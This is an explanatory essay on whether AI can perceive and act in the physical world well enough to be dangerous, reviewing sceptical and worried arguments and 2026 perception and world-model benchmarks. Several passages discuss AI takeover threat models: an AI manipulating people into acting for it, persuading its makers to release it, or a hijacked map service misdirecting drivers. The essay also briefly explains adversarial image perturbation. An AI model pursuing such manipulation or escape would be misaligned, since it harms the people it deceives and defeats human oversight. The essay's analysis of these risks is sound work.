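# Can AI systems perceive and act in the physical world well enough to be dangerous?

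## What the question means and how the argument runs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers and output data, such as text, images, program code, or numbers that another machine may turn into movement. Physical harm happens only when something moves, whether a car, a robot arm, a chemical in a pipe or a person following instructions. So how dangerous AI could become depends partly on how well it can perceive the physical world and act in it. Writers on AI risk have argued about this for at least a decade. Some hold that a program without a body can do little harm outside computing. Others think it could easily get people or existing machines to act for it, or that robots will soon let it act directly. The dispute mixes questions of engineering and physics with a question about what the word "dangerous" covers.

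### Sensing, predicting and acting

A machine that has to pick up a cup from a table starts with sensors, which are devices that turn physical quantities into numbers. A camera measures light, for example, and a pad in the fingertip measures pressure. The machine's software has to work out from those numbers where the cup is, which way the handle points, and roughly how heavy and slippery the cup might be. This software is usually a model, which in AI means a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune on examples until the outputs are right often enough. The software also has to predict, at least crudely, what a movement will do, such as whether the cup will tip over if the fingers close at a certain point. It then sends a command to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that produce movement. After the hand moves, the sensors measure again, and the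 software works out the next command from the new measurements.

An object's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A loose cup has six, since it can shift along three directions and turn about three axes. An arm therefore needs at least six joints, suitably arranged, to bring its hand to any position and angle within reach, and a hand with jointed fingers can add a dozen more. The software must continually choose a setting for every joint. With ten possible settings per joint, six joints allow a million combinations and twenty allow 10²⁰.

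Nobody searches through all of those. The problem is manageable largely because of feedback control, which means repeatedly acting, measuring the result and correcting, instead of carrying out a fixed plan. If the corrections come quickly, a rather poor prediction can be good enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the arm starts 40 centimetres from the cup and that every movement misses by 2 per cent of its length. A single planned movement would miss by 8 millimetres, perhaps enough to knock the cup over. If the arm measures again and makes a second movement of 8 millimetres, it misses by 0.16 millimetres, plus any error from the camera.

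A robot's controller has to take measurements quickly. A cup that slips from the robot's fingers falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, and a controller that measures ten times a second may not detect the slip until the cup has fallen that far. A controller that measures a thousand times a second can detect it after the cup has fallen about five thousandths of a millimetre.

The answer depends on which kind of AI system is meant. A general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a large model trained mainly on text, images and code, and not built for robots. A robot model is trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction ("pick up the cup") into movements. A general-purpose model may be able to describe how to lift a cup but not to produce the stream of joint commands that lifts one. Physical Intelligence, a company that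 develops robot models, compares the difference to violin lessons, where even an expert's instructions are little more than a starting point and the student has to practise. The company says a robot is worse off than the student because it lacks the basic skills, such as gripping a knife, that the instructions take for granted.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reached adult level at checkers and intelligence tests fairly easily, while getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old child was very hard and perhaps impossible. He argued that animals have had a billion years to evolve sensing and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people underrate how hard it is to see and walk. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's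 *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines (noughts and crosses) or hard for both (predicting share prices), and leaving those out produces the pattern almost automatically. Computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips made object recognition much better. The paradox fairly describes what early researchers found, but the progress in vision suggests it is an unreliable guide to which skills will stay hard.

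### What "dangerous" can mean

In the plainest sense, a machine is dangerous if it can injure people near it, as an industrial arm can by swinging into a worker. This takes hardly any intelligence, only a strong motor and a person within reach. Better sensing would generally make such a machine safer.

In large-scale harm through equipment or people, an AI system hurts many people using vehicles, industrial plant or weapons that it controls, or through people who act on its instructions. Here the system's competence becomes part of the danger. One reader of the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, gave the example of a hostile AI inside an online map service, which could send large numbers of drivers anywhere and disrupt the flow of goods. The AI would not have to move anything itself, because the drivers already trust the map and would follow its directions.

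"Dangerous" can also mean capable of causing harm from which humanity could not recover. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) defines an existential threat as anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, uses "defeat" for a situation in which everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation and a less informed public.

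People who argue about "danger" without saying which of these they mean tend to misunderstand each other. When the reader proposed the hijacked map service, someone replied that they had trouble seeing how traffic jams and consumer drones could lead to taking over the world. The reader answered that it depends on what "taking over the world" means. Both had a point, because a city-wide traffic jam can kill people in ambulances but doesn't threaten the species. Similarly, a record of accidents with factory robots is very weak evidence about extinction, and doubts about extinction are no reason to dismiss large-scale harm.

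### The sceptical argument

Kyle Munkittrick, in Discover Magazine's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, writes that he came to doubt the warnings while reading a list of things a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might do to humanity. The list included removing the atmosphere, and he asked how an AI would do that. He argues that all such warnings presume an AI can act on the world beyond computers. Even Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, could attack only because the armed forces had connected it to nuclear missiles and robot soldiers. "I can't see how AGI gets hands", he writes, referring to artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

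Sceptics seldom write the reasoning out in full, but it comes to something like this:

1. A catastrophe requires physical effects.
2. Physical effects on that scale require skilled perception and action on the part of the AI.
3. AI systems lack this skill, or else physical law caps it below the level that a catastrophe would take.
4. Therefore AI is not a catastrophic danger.

"Catastrophe" here means large-scale or unrecoverable harm. The argument does not address whether a single machine can injure someone, which sceptics can accept.

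The sceptical argument also challenges only the capability part of the usual case for worry, not the claims about goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a version of that case in which highly capable AI systems are likely to end up with bad goals, and a set of such systems "would be capable of taking control over the future from humans". Other critics do the reverse. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a recent book on AI extinction, grants that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and finds the weak points in other parts of the case. So a person can reject the sceptical argument entirely and still not expect a disaster.

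Few people dispute that a catastrophe requires physical effects (premise 1) when the catastrophe consists of deaths. Those who do dispute it define catastrophe more broadly. Another of Lee's readers worried more about a slow slide into AI authoritarianism than about overnight extinction, and such a regime could rely mostly on records, rules and obedience. It is unclear whether this contradicts the premise, since the regime's police and prisons would be physical.

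Most of the worried camp instead denies that the AI itself needs physical skill (premise 2). In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. On this view, an AI needs no body because it can get people to act for it. The writer and programmer Maciej Cegłowski defends the premise in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Stephen Hawking, he argues, could have understood feline psychology deeply and still been unable to get an unwilling cat into its carrier. He adds that Einstein, who was able-bodied, would also have had to use force on a determined cat, and his intelligence would have helped him little.

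The cat example works only if Hawking has no one to help him. With an assistant, or money to hire one, he could get the cat into the carrier. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply roughly this way, and the more careful sceptics have anticipated it. Munkittrick calls it preposterous that an AI would talk its own makers into releasing it, but even if it did, he doubts that a few dupes could open a giant factory that runs without human help. Lee, replying to readers who had raised Karnofsky's essay, makes a similar point about armies, arguing that a large factory needs permits in most rich countries, that the workforce would become suspicious, and that somebody would inform the government well before the robots were ready. These sceptics no longer rely on the simple claim that an AI has no hands. They claim instead that its human helpers would be too few or too slow, or would attract attention, which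 is harder to judge by reasoning alone.

Premise 3 contains two different claims joined by an "or". One is that AI lacks physical skill, and there is good recent evidence for some version of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), researchers behind two leading humanoid robots conceded that their machines could not yet reliably handle just any set of stairs or doorway. Critics mostly accept such findings but deny that these limits will last. Narayanan describes confidence that robotics will stay hard as false comfort, since a breakthrough could come as it did in vision. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. If they are right, an AI good enough at writing software could remove much of the obstacle. Narayanan agrees with them about very little else. He regards superhuman reasoning as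 a myth and expects even real breakthroughs to spread slowly.

The remaining claim is that physical law caps what any AI could do. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, lists some of the laws that would limit a thinking machine. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and no one can know a particle's position and momentum with complete accuracy or say for certain when an atom will decay. He also lists limits from mathematics, such as problems that no computer can solve, however fast. Walsh still expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and he thought that the physical limits on an electronic machine would probably lie well beyond the biological limits on a human brain. His doubts concern a runaway, in which a machine improves itself at an exponential rate. Critics of the claim can likewise accept all of these limits and deny that any of them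 is low enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Three kinds of limit

People debating this question often overlook what "cannot" means. The claim that a robot cannot open an unfamiliar door describes a limit measured in today's systems, and next year's robot may not share it.

Limits on practical engineering last longer. They include overheating motors, batteries that run down, the cost of collecting training data for robots, and Lee's factory permits. These limits depend on time, money and other people's consent rather than on any law of nature. Cegłowski makes this distinction for computer chips. He thinks the fundamental physical limits to their improvement are far off, but economic or political limits might arrive much sooner. One of Walsh's examples shows how improvement can hit a ceiling without any physical limit. If each generation of a self-improving system gains half as much as the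 one before, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their sum never reaches 2. A different method of improvement might escape that ceiling.

A limit on any possible intelligence is one that no method can overcome, and the speed of light is the clearest example. Such limits are permanent, so they appeal to anyone who wants lasting reassurance. But a sceptic who relies on them has to show where they lie as well as that they exist, since humans are bound by the same laws of physics and have still built nuclear weapons.

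Much of the sceptical argument's force comes from switching between these. If premise 2 holds, evidence that robots struggle with doors supports the conclusion that AI is not a catastrophic danger *now*. To reach the conclusion without the "now", a sceptic needs a forecast about engineering or a proof about physics, and evidence about doors is neither. Munkittrick is fairly careful here. He tells his readers not to worry until the economy runs solely on robot labour, which concedes that his reassurance could stop being true.

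The worried side makes the opposite mistake. One of Lee's readers wrote that the only limits anyone can reason about for a superintelligence are its goals and the laws of physics. That leaves out practical engineering, as though anything physics allows were already within reach. Removing the atmosphere may well break no law of physics, but it would take equipment, a great deal of energy, and enough time to finish before anyone intervened.

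## What machines can see, measure and feel

A digital camera's sensor cells collect red, green and blue light for a fraction of a second and turn the amounts into numbers, three for each pixel. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore gives the computer 150,528 numbers, none of which shows where a cup begins or ends.

Many general-purpose models start by cutting a picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each holding 768 numbers (three color values per pixel). The model multiplies these numbers by weights fixed during training to produce a new list for each patch, and adds a code for the patch's position. Then, over several steps, it combines information from different patches. In a picture of a cup, the numbers for a curved white edge come to depend on the handle next to it. From the final lists, the model computes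 a description ("a white cup, handle to the left") or, if engineers trained it to, the corners of a box around the cup.

A patch's place in the picture corresponds to a direction from the camera, so the direction of the cup is fairly easy to work out, but its distance is harder. A cup 8 cm wide at 1 metre covers as many pixels as one 16 cm wide at 2 metres, so a single picture fits any number of different scenes. The model has to infer a likely scene from the usual sizes of objects, their shadows, and which objects cover others. People with one eye shut use much the same cues, and a well-made doll's house can fool them too.

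A second camera helps a machine judge distance, because a near object shifts more between two viewpoints than a far one. The distance is fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 800 pixels and a gap of 7.5 cm, a cup shifts by 60 pixels at 1 metre but only 6 at 10 metres. A one-pixel error in the measured shift changes the estimated distance by less than 2 cm at 1 metre and by as much as 2 metres at 10 metres.

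### Lidar, force and touch

Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of laser light as it travels to a surface and back. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of that size changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Lidar works in the dark and does not depend on guesses about an object's usual size, but it works poorly on glass and mirrors. The cheaper kind scans only one horizontal plane, so it misses a table top above that plane or a staircase leading down below it.

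Cameras and lidar can't measure weight. A full steel flask and an empty one may look identical, and a dry floor can look like a slippery one. A still image contains clues to mass and friction, such as the material, but a robot has to touch something to measure either. A force sensor in the wrist measures the slight bend in a piece of metal when the arm lifts the flask, and pressure pads in the fingertips detect where the flask presses and whether it has begun to slide.

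The measurement matters because grip depends on friction. Two fingers that each squeeze with force N can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient, which measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 300-gram cup weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to squeeze with 3 newtons, but if the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each has to squeeze with 7.5. A robot that relies on camera images alone may drop the wet cup or crush a paper one.

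### Physical limits on sensing

Light spreads slightly as it passes through a round opening, an effect called diffraction, so a point in the scene becomes a small disc in the image. The smallest angle at which a lens can separate two points is about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the lens. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 billionths of a metre, so a lens 5 mm wide has a limit of about 0.000134 radians, or 1.3 cm at a distance of 100 metres. A camera with this lens could make out a person at that range but not the buttons on their shirt.

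Light also arrives as separate photons, at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is 1 per cent of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100, which is why pictures taken at dusk look grainy. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. The camera receives no light from a surface hidden behind something else, however good the lens.

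These limits don't help the sceptic much, because the physics of sensing probably doesn't keep AI below the level of ability needed to cause a catastrophe. Human pupils are roughly 2 to 8 mm wide, so eyes are subject to the same diffraction limit as the 5 mm lens, and people can't see through walls either. Machines can also use bigger lenses. A lens 50 cm wide would reduce the blur at 100 metres to about a tenth of a millimetre, unless turbulence in the air limited it first.

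Ordinary engineering errors matter more at close range. If a robot's camera points 1° away from where the software assumes, the software misplaces a cup 1 metre away by about 17 mm. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has only 1 cm to spare on each side of a cup 6 cm wide, so one of its fingers would come down on the rim.

Feedback from a crooked camera can still guide a robot's hand to a cup if both are in view. The tilt shifts both by nearly the same amount, so the software can steer by the gap between them. If only the cup is in view, measuring again with the same camera repeats the error.

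### How well general-purpose models judge a scene

Good sensors are of little use if the model misreads their output, and the 2026 evidence on how well models read it is mixed. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, put 522 questions about photographs and video clips to 25 models and 20 people. One question was whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, with no scale marked. The people and models answered in their own words, and a separate AI model graded the answers. People got 93.1 per cent right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 per cent, or 6.6 per cent when the researchers withheld the pictures. On the physical and spatial questions alone, the gap was slightly wider, at 94.9 per cent against 53.6.

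The researchers also attributed 53 per cent of 8,573 failed answers to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the way it faced, 41 per cent to wrong inferences about things the picture did not show, and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning. When they gave some of the models software tools for a closer look, the number of missed clues fell from 154 to 110. Enlarging a photograph doesn't add information about distance, and mistakes about depth, where a model assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101.

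The way Guo and colleagues selected their questions gives some reason to discount the 40-point gap. They kept only questions whose answers their reviewers unanimously agreed on, and dropped any that a close-up would settle, which left 522 of the original 3,466. The first rule nearly guarantees that people score well, and the second probably removes questions that models do well on. Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox rests on a skewed choice of tasks, and a milder form of that complaint applies here. The gap is large for questions of this type, but it isn't an average over all visual tasks.

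With different questions, a model can outscore people. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models and people a picture, a description of how one object would move, and a multiple-choice question about the scene afterwards, such as which object would then be nearest. On photographs of real tabletops, people got 77.2 per cent right and Astra got 89.9. People often answered as if nothing had moved. In simulated rooms, people scored 64.2 per cent and Astra 60.2. The comparison is rough because the human sample was twelve volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, they did not answer the same subsets of questions as the models, and the tabletop pictures came from public videos that may have been in the models' training data.

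The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues marked the relevant objects with coloured dots and stated the movement in centimetres, so the models did not have to work out which details mattered. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* they did, and their most common failure was missing the decisive clue. The models had trouble with depth in both tests. In the simulated rooms, Astra answered 98 per cent of the left-or-right questions correctly, but 23 per cent of those that asked for the three nearest objects. On those questions people got 25 per cent, and guessing would give 5. Showing the models the scene after the move did not improve their answers about the nearest objects, so the difficulty was judging distance from one image.

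Training can improve a model's judgement of distance. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 420,000 questions about simulated rooms. Its score on kinds of room that were not in its training data rose from 46.9 to 76.3 per cent, above both Astra and the volunteers. Its score on real tabletops rose only to 59.6 per cent. Even so, weak judgement of distance looks more like a gap in training than a permanent limit.

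*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, fits this pattern. It compared six general-purpose models with published human scores and specialist vision software on 55 existing benchmarks. Astra matched people on spatial reasoning in flat images (96.0 against 95.8) and came fairly close across several views (89.6 against 94.1). It fell well behind at locating a described object in three dimensions (73.8 against 95.0), and its reconstructions of 3D scenes had about 2.3 times the error of a specialist program. A robot's builders can install the specialist program or a lidar, so the robot need not share the general-purpose model's weakness.

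*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better measurements would help models act in a simulated world of bricks and mechanical puzzles. The models received only pictures, with rulers drawn into the scene, and had to turn the camera and move parts without hitting anything. On eight of the hardest puzzles, the three strongest models averaged 65.1 points out of 100. Given a correct plan, they averaged 80.3 but still had 5.2 collisions per attempt. When the researchers also supplied the exact position of every part, the average score rose to 96.6 and collisions fell to 0.5 per attempt.

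So these models mostly lacked accurate positions, and had less trouble deciding what to do with them. This weakens the sceptic's case, because engineers can supply positions with better sensors. However, the test was a simulation. It used exact data that no real sensor delivers, and it paused while the models computed their next move. Hidden surfaces were also a problem. On puzzles where parts blocked the view, fixing the camera in place cut the score from 58.3 to 37.8.

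In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), models directed a small wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter, using a stereo camera, a lidar that scanned one plane, and a map. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while three people operating the same robot remotely averaged 95 per cent. These older figures are still cited in this debate.

The models in that test are now a year old, and navigation scores have risen since, at least in simulation. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test in a virtual world, Astra completed 85.6 per cent of its tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9. Five of the eight models finished fewer than half, and every one of them did worse indoors. Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra scored 78 per cent at finding objects in simulated homes. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 40 per cent on Butter-Bench,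 which used a real robot and also tested whether a model waited for someone to take the butter. Even so, the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models.

A model that scores well on one kind of visual perception can score badly on another. *HumanPhys* (2026) tests how well models perceive people, which matters to anyone standing near a robot. SpatialEvo, a model trained for spatial reasoning, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at judging where people were moving, by 67.16 to 58.75, but scored only 3.90 at judging where they were looking. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), another spatial benchmark, warns against treating its scores as evidence that a model is reliable where physical safety is at stake.

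### When the picture misleads

All these tests used fairly ordinary pictures. A model can do much worse on out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those it was trained on, such as a road sign half covered in snow or a chair seen from directly below. It usually still produces an answer, which may sound as sure as a correct one.

People can also alter an image on purpose. Suppose that changing one of the image's 150,528 numbers by 1 per cent moves a model's score for "stop sign" by 0.00001. Random changes of that size to all the numbers would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.004. But someone who knows how each number affects the score can choose changes that all move it in the same direction, for a total of 1.5, which may be enough to change the model's answer. A person would notice little or no difference in the image. Real models are more complicated, but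 they respond to small changes similarly enough for this method to work.

Software that enhances a picture can also introduce errors. Rasheed and colleagues asked Astra, working with an image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but it showed five pins instead of four and a different lane number. A robot using the brightened picture to steer would avoid a pin that wasn't there.

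Misperception clearly makes a system more dangerous to people nearby, though it may not increase other kinds of danger. Models in Butter-Bench often failed to tell stairs from ramps, and one drove its robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them so it could warn people. The robot was small, but a forklift making the same mistake could kill someone.

Misperception mostly hinders deliberate harm on a large scale. If a plan needs twenty correct readings in a row and the system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. But if the system notices each error and can take that reading once more with the same accuracy, the chance of success rises to about 95 per cent.

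That calculation assumes that a second look is independent of the first, but often it isn't. An altered sign or a crooked camera misleads the model every time it looks. In SpaceAct, between 44 and 71 per cent of collisions, depending on the model, were followed by another collision on the next turn, even though the software had just shown the model what it had hit. Such persistent errors would stop many plans that depend on precise handling, but would do less to stop a plan that tolerates mistakes. They also give a malicious person a way to make a well-behaved machine harm the people around it, by changing what its cameras record.

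## Predicting what objects will do

A robot that measures again after every movement can usually manage with rough predictions. But sometimes it has nothing to measure or gets no second try. When a child runs behind a parked van, a self-driving car has to slow down for someone its sensors can't detect. When a robot knocks a glass off a table, the glass will break before the robot can correct its mistake. In these cases the software needs intuitive physics, meaning everyday expectations about objects, such as that they still exist when hidden and don't pass through one another.

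Researchers call the part of a system that predicts what will happen next a world model. Engineers can write one by hand or train one on video. The handwritten kind is a physics simulator, which applies stated equations in short steps. For a falling ball, it adds a little to the speed at each step and then moves the ball by the speed times the length of the step. With steps of a tenth of a second, a simple simulator puts the ball 59 cm down after 0.3 seconds, when the right answer is 44 cm. With steps of a thousandth of a second, it is wrong by only 1.5 mm. (In some systems small errors grow exponentially, which is called chaos, and shorter steps then help much less.)

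Someone has to give a simulator a list of the objects in a scene, with their shapes, masses and friction. Its equations then hold even for events that nobody has filmed. For example, if the user changes gravity from 9.8 to 1.6 m/s², a simulated ball falls as it would on the Moon. A model trained on video doesn't need the list, but it may be wrong about scenes unlike its training videos.

### How a model learns from video

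A training clip might have 16 frames, each 224 pixels wide and high. The training software cuts the clip into 1,568 blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep, and hides most of them. A neural network receives the remaining blocks and predicts the hidden ones. The software compares the prediction with the actual blocks, calculates how much each of the network's weights contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this millions of times with other clips. Nobody has to label the videos, because the hidden blocks are the correct answers. To fill in the block where a rolling ball should be, the network has to make some use of the ball's earlier speed, and researchers hope it learns physics this way.

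*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of model that differ in what they predict. VideoMAE predicts the missing pixels in hidden blocks of a video, so much of its training goes into details that almost no one could predict, such as the flutter of leaves. V-JEPA, developed at Meta, instead predicts lists of numbers that a second network produces to summarize the hidden blocks. If the second network produced the same list for every block, the first could match it perfectly, but the summary would be useless. To prevent this, engineers don't train the second network to reduce the error, and instead set its weights to a slow-moving average of the first network's. The third family is video generators, such as LTX-Video. Engineers add random noise to a clip and train the network to predict that noise. The trained network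 can then turn pure noise into a new video by removing noise step by step. Some robot models, called world-action models, build on such generators and predict video frames and movements together.

### Measuring surprise

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one and time how long they look at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the child expected something else. As Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, explain, AI researchers borrowed this violation-of-expectation test and replaced looking time with a surprise score, which measures how far the model's prediction was from what the video then showed. For a matched pair of clips, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write it as

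S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average prediction error. If S is positive, the model passes on that pair. A coin flip would pass half the time, so a model that scores 50 per cent has shown no grasp of physics.

In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small world model's surprise score rose whenever an object jumped to a random place, as it should. But the score only measures prediction error, and a prediction can be wrong for reasons unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) uses a set of clips designed to separate the causes. In each clip, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling.

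| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Above a platform | possible | impossible |
| Above a gap | impossible | possible |

If surprise tracked physics, it would be higher when the ball stops in mid-air over a gap and when it falls through a platform. V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA, had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it fell, over both gaps and platforms. Because this is the correct pattern for gaps but not for platforms, the model would have appeared to understand that objects need support if the benchmark had contained only gaps. Hristov and colleagues also classified clips as impossible when surprise exceeded a single threshold. This rule was right 81 per cent of the time over gaps and 27 per cent over platforms, and it wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips.

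A model's surprise, measured as prediction error, can also come from parts of a clip unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and measured the error only there. For a small V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by babies, this local score disagreed with the whole-clip score on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed on the whole-clip score but failed on the local one. In the other 24, averaging over the whole clip hid a correct local result, so the usual score can also underrate a model.

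### Scores on three benchmarks

IntPhys 2, released by Bordes and colleagues in 2025, is a widely used test of this kind. Each of its 253 main scenes has four clips, two possible and two impossible, in realistic computer-generated surroundings, often filmed with a moving camera. In the impossible clips, objects may vanish behind a screen, change their properties, jump from place to place or pass through something solid. People classified 96.44 per cent of the clips correctly. Su and colleagues tested four models, including V-JEPA 2, using the surprise score, and the models scored between 50 and 54 per cent.

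Those scores may understate what the models have learned. Researchers can check by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a finished model's internal numbers. With the simplest probe, V-JEPA 2 scored about 58 per cent in the tests by Hristov and colleagues. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores between roughly 55 and 68 per cent for every model it tested, including video generators. Punzo and colleagues used a more powerful probe that could compare moments in time, and marked a scene as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings meet that condition, so chance is about 17 per cent. With this probe, VideoMAE scored 73.9 per cent and V-JEPA 2 scored 66 per cent.

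That is far above chance, but the researchers trained the probe on 604 labelled clips from the same benchmark and tested it on only 51 scenes. They also shuffled the frames, which should ruin the score, since a ball that rolls behind a screen and fails to come out is odd only if the frames are in order. Shuffling cut most models' scores by 16 to 27 points. The score of V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version, didn't change, so its probe must have relied on something other than the order of events. These models seem to hold some information about what is possible but use little of it in their own predictions. A robot that planned with those predictions would therefore benefit little from that information.

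*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators on pairs of simulated clips that looked alike, except that one broke a law of physics, such as by showing a ball that bounced back too strongly. The researchers added the same noise to both clips and compared how well the generator predicted it in each. A smaller error should mean that the generator treats the clip as more likely. The score is the share of pairs in which the impossible clip had the smaller error, so lower is better and 50 per cent is chance.

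The best of twelve generators, Hunyuan T2V, still favoured the impossible clip in 43.6 per cent of pairs. Error rates varied widely by topic. Wan2.1-T2V-14B, which came a close second, erred on 13.3 per cent of the pairs with pendulums and 64 per cent of those with rivers. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50 per cent, so a rate well above that must have another cause. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the impossible motion may be easier to model, which would be similar to the problem with the falling ball. To check their measure, they had people rate the physics in the generators' videos. The two rankings of the generators agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.44. Their method needs access to a generator's internal errors, so it can't be used on the commercial systems.

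Physics-IQ, by Motamed and colleagues (2025), tests video generators on film of real events. A generator receives the start of an event and continues it, and software compares the result with film of what happened. Because even real repeats differ, the researchers filmed every event twice and used the match between the two films, rather than a human score, as the 100 per cent mark. In the first results, from early 2025, no generator reached a third of that. Those generators are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the newest ones.

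### The same accuracy with different mistakes

V-JEPA 2 nearly matches people on another task. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Physion, a benchmark with 1,200 simulated test clips of objects such as dominoes, towers and falling cloth. After watching about a second and a half of a clip, the viewer predicts whether two marked objects will touch. People were right 74.2 per cent of the time, and V-JEPA 2, with a probe trained on about 8,000 other clips, 73.2 per cent.

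Li and colleagues trained the probe eight times from different random starting points, then compared its majority answer on each clip with the majority answer of about 100 people. The two differed on 26.4 per cent of the clips. If two sets of answers are each 74 per cent correct and their mistakes are unrelated, they should differ on about 38 per cent, so V-JEPA 2 shares some of its mistakes with people, but far from all. When the researchers split the people at random into two groups, the groups' majorities differed on only 4.8 per cent.

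That last figure overstates how often two individuals would agree, because taking the majority of fifty people averages out individual mistakes. It is fairer to compare the model's agreement with people to its agreement with itself. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two halves of the eight trained probes scored 0.80 with each other, while the model and people scored 0.48. Random variation between probes therefore doesn't explain the difference.

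The disagreements also follow a pattern. V-JEPA 2 did better than people on chains of linked objects (75.6 against 63.8 per cent) and worse on dominoes (58.2 against 68.7). In the few clips where the objects were already touching when the video stopped, it disagreed with people only 10.5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people run a rough simulation in their heads, while the models rely more on cues in the visible scene. DINOv2, trained only on still images, scored 66.9 per cent with the same kind of probe, so a model can evidently do quite well without having learned from motion. On the clips that most people got wrong, V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4 per cent and people scored 30.7. It seems to have been guessing on these clips, while a plausible but false impression misled people.

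None of this proves that V-JEPA 2 doesn't simulate. Li and colleagues tried to predict where the model would disagree with people. Features of the visible part of a clip didn't help, but features of what happened afterwards helped somewhat. Because those later features are related to the right answer, the researchers call the result suggestive. They also acknowledge that the model may contain something like a simulation that their probe didn't detect, and that larger models might behave differently. The mismatch with people is better established than its cause. On a second benchmark, which depends on hidden properties such as mass and friction, the model got about 70 per cent right and disagreed with people on half the clips.

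This affects how safe a machine is to work beside. People tend to expect a machine to make mistakes on the tasks they would find hard themselves. A warehouse worker can see that one falling stack of boxes will knock over the next, and may assume that a robot with the same overall accuracy will predict it too.

### Rules or remembered cases

Kang, Yue and colleagues had already suggested in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) that video models imitate examples instead of applying rules. They trained generators on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws. The generators' predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos but failed outside that range, even with larger models and more data. A system that had learned that an object keeps its speed unless a force acts on it could have applied that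 rule at any speed. The generators instead imitated the most similar training clip. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape, even though colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

Generators have improved since. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, larger generators made fewer errors. Those trained on more video also made fewer, though that trend was less clear. But *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model that handles both text and video and can state the rules. The model answered all 22 physics questions correctly in words, but its videos of the same situations often broke the laws it had just applied. Adding the correct prediction to the instructions changed the videos but didn't reliably fix them. The test covered one series of models and four physical mechanisms.

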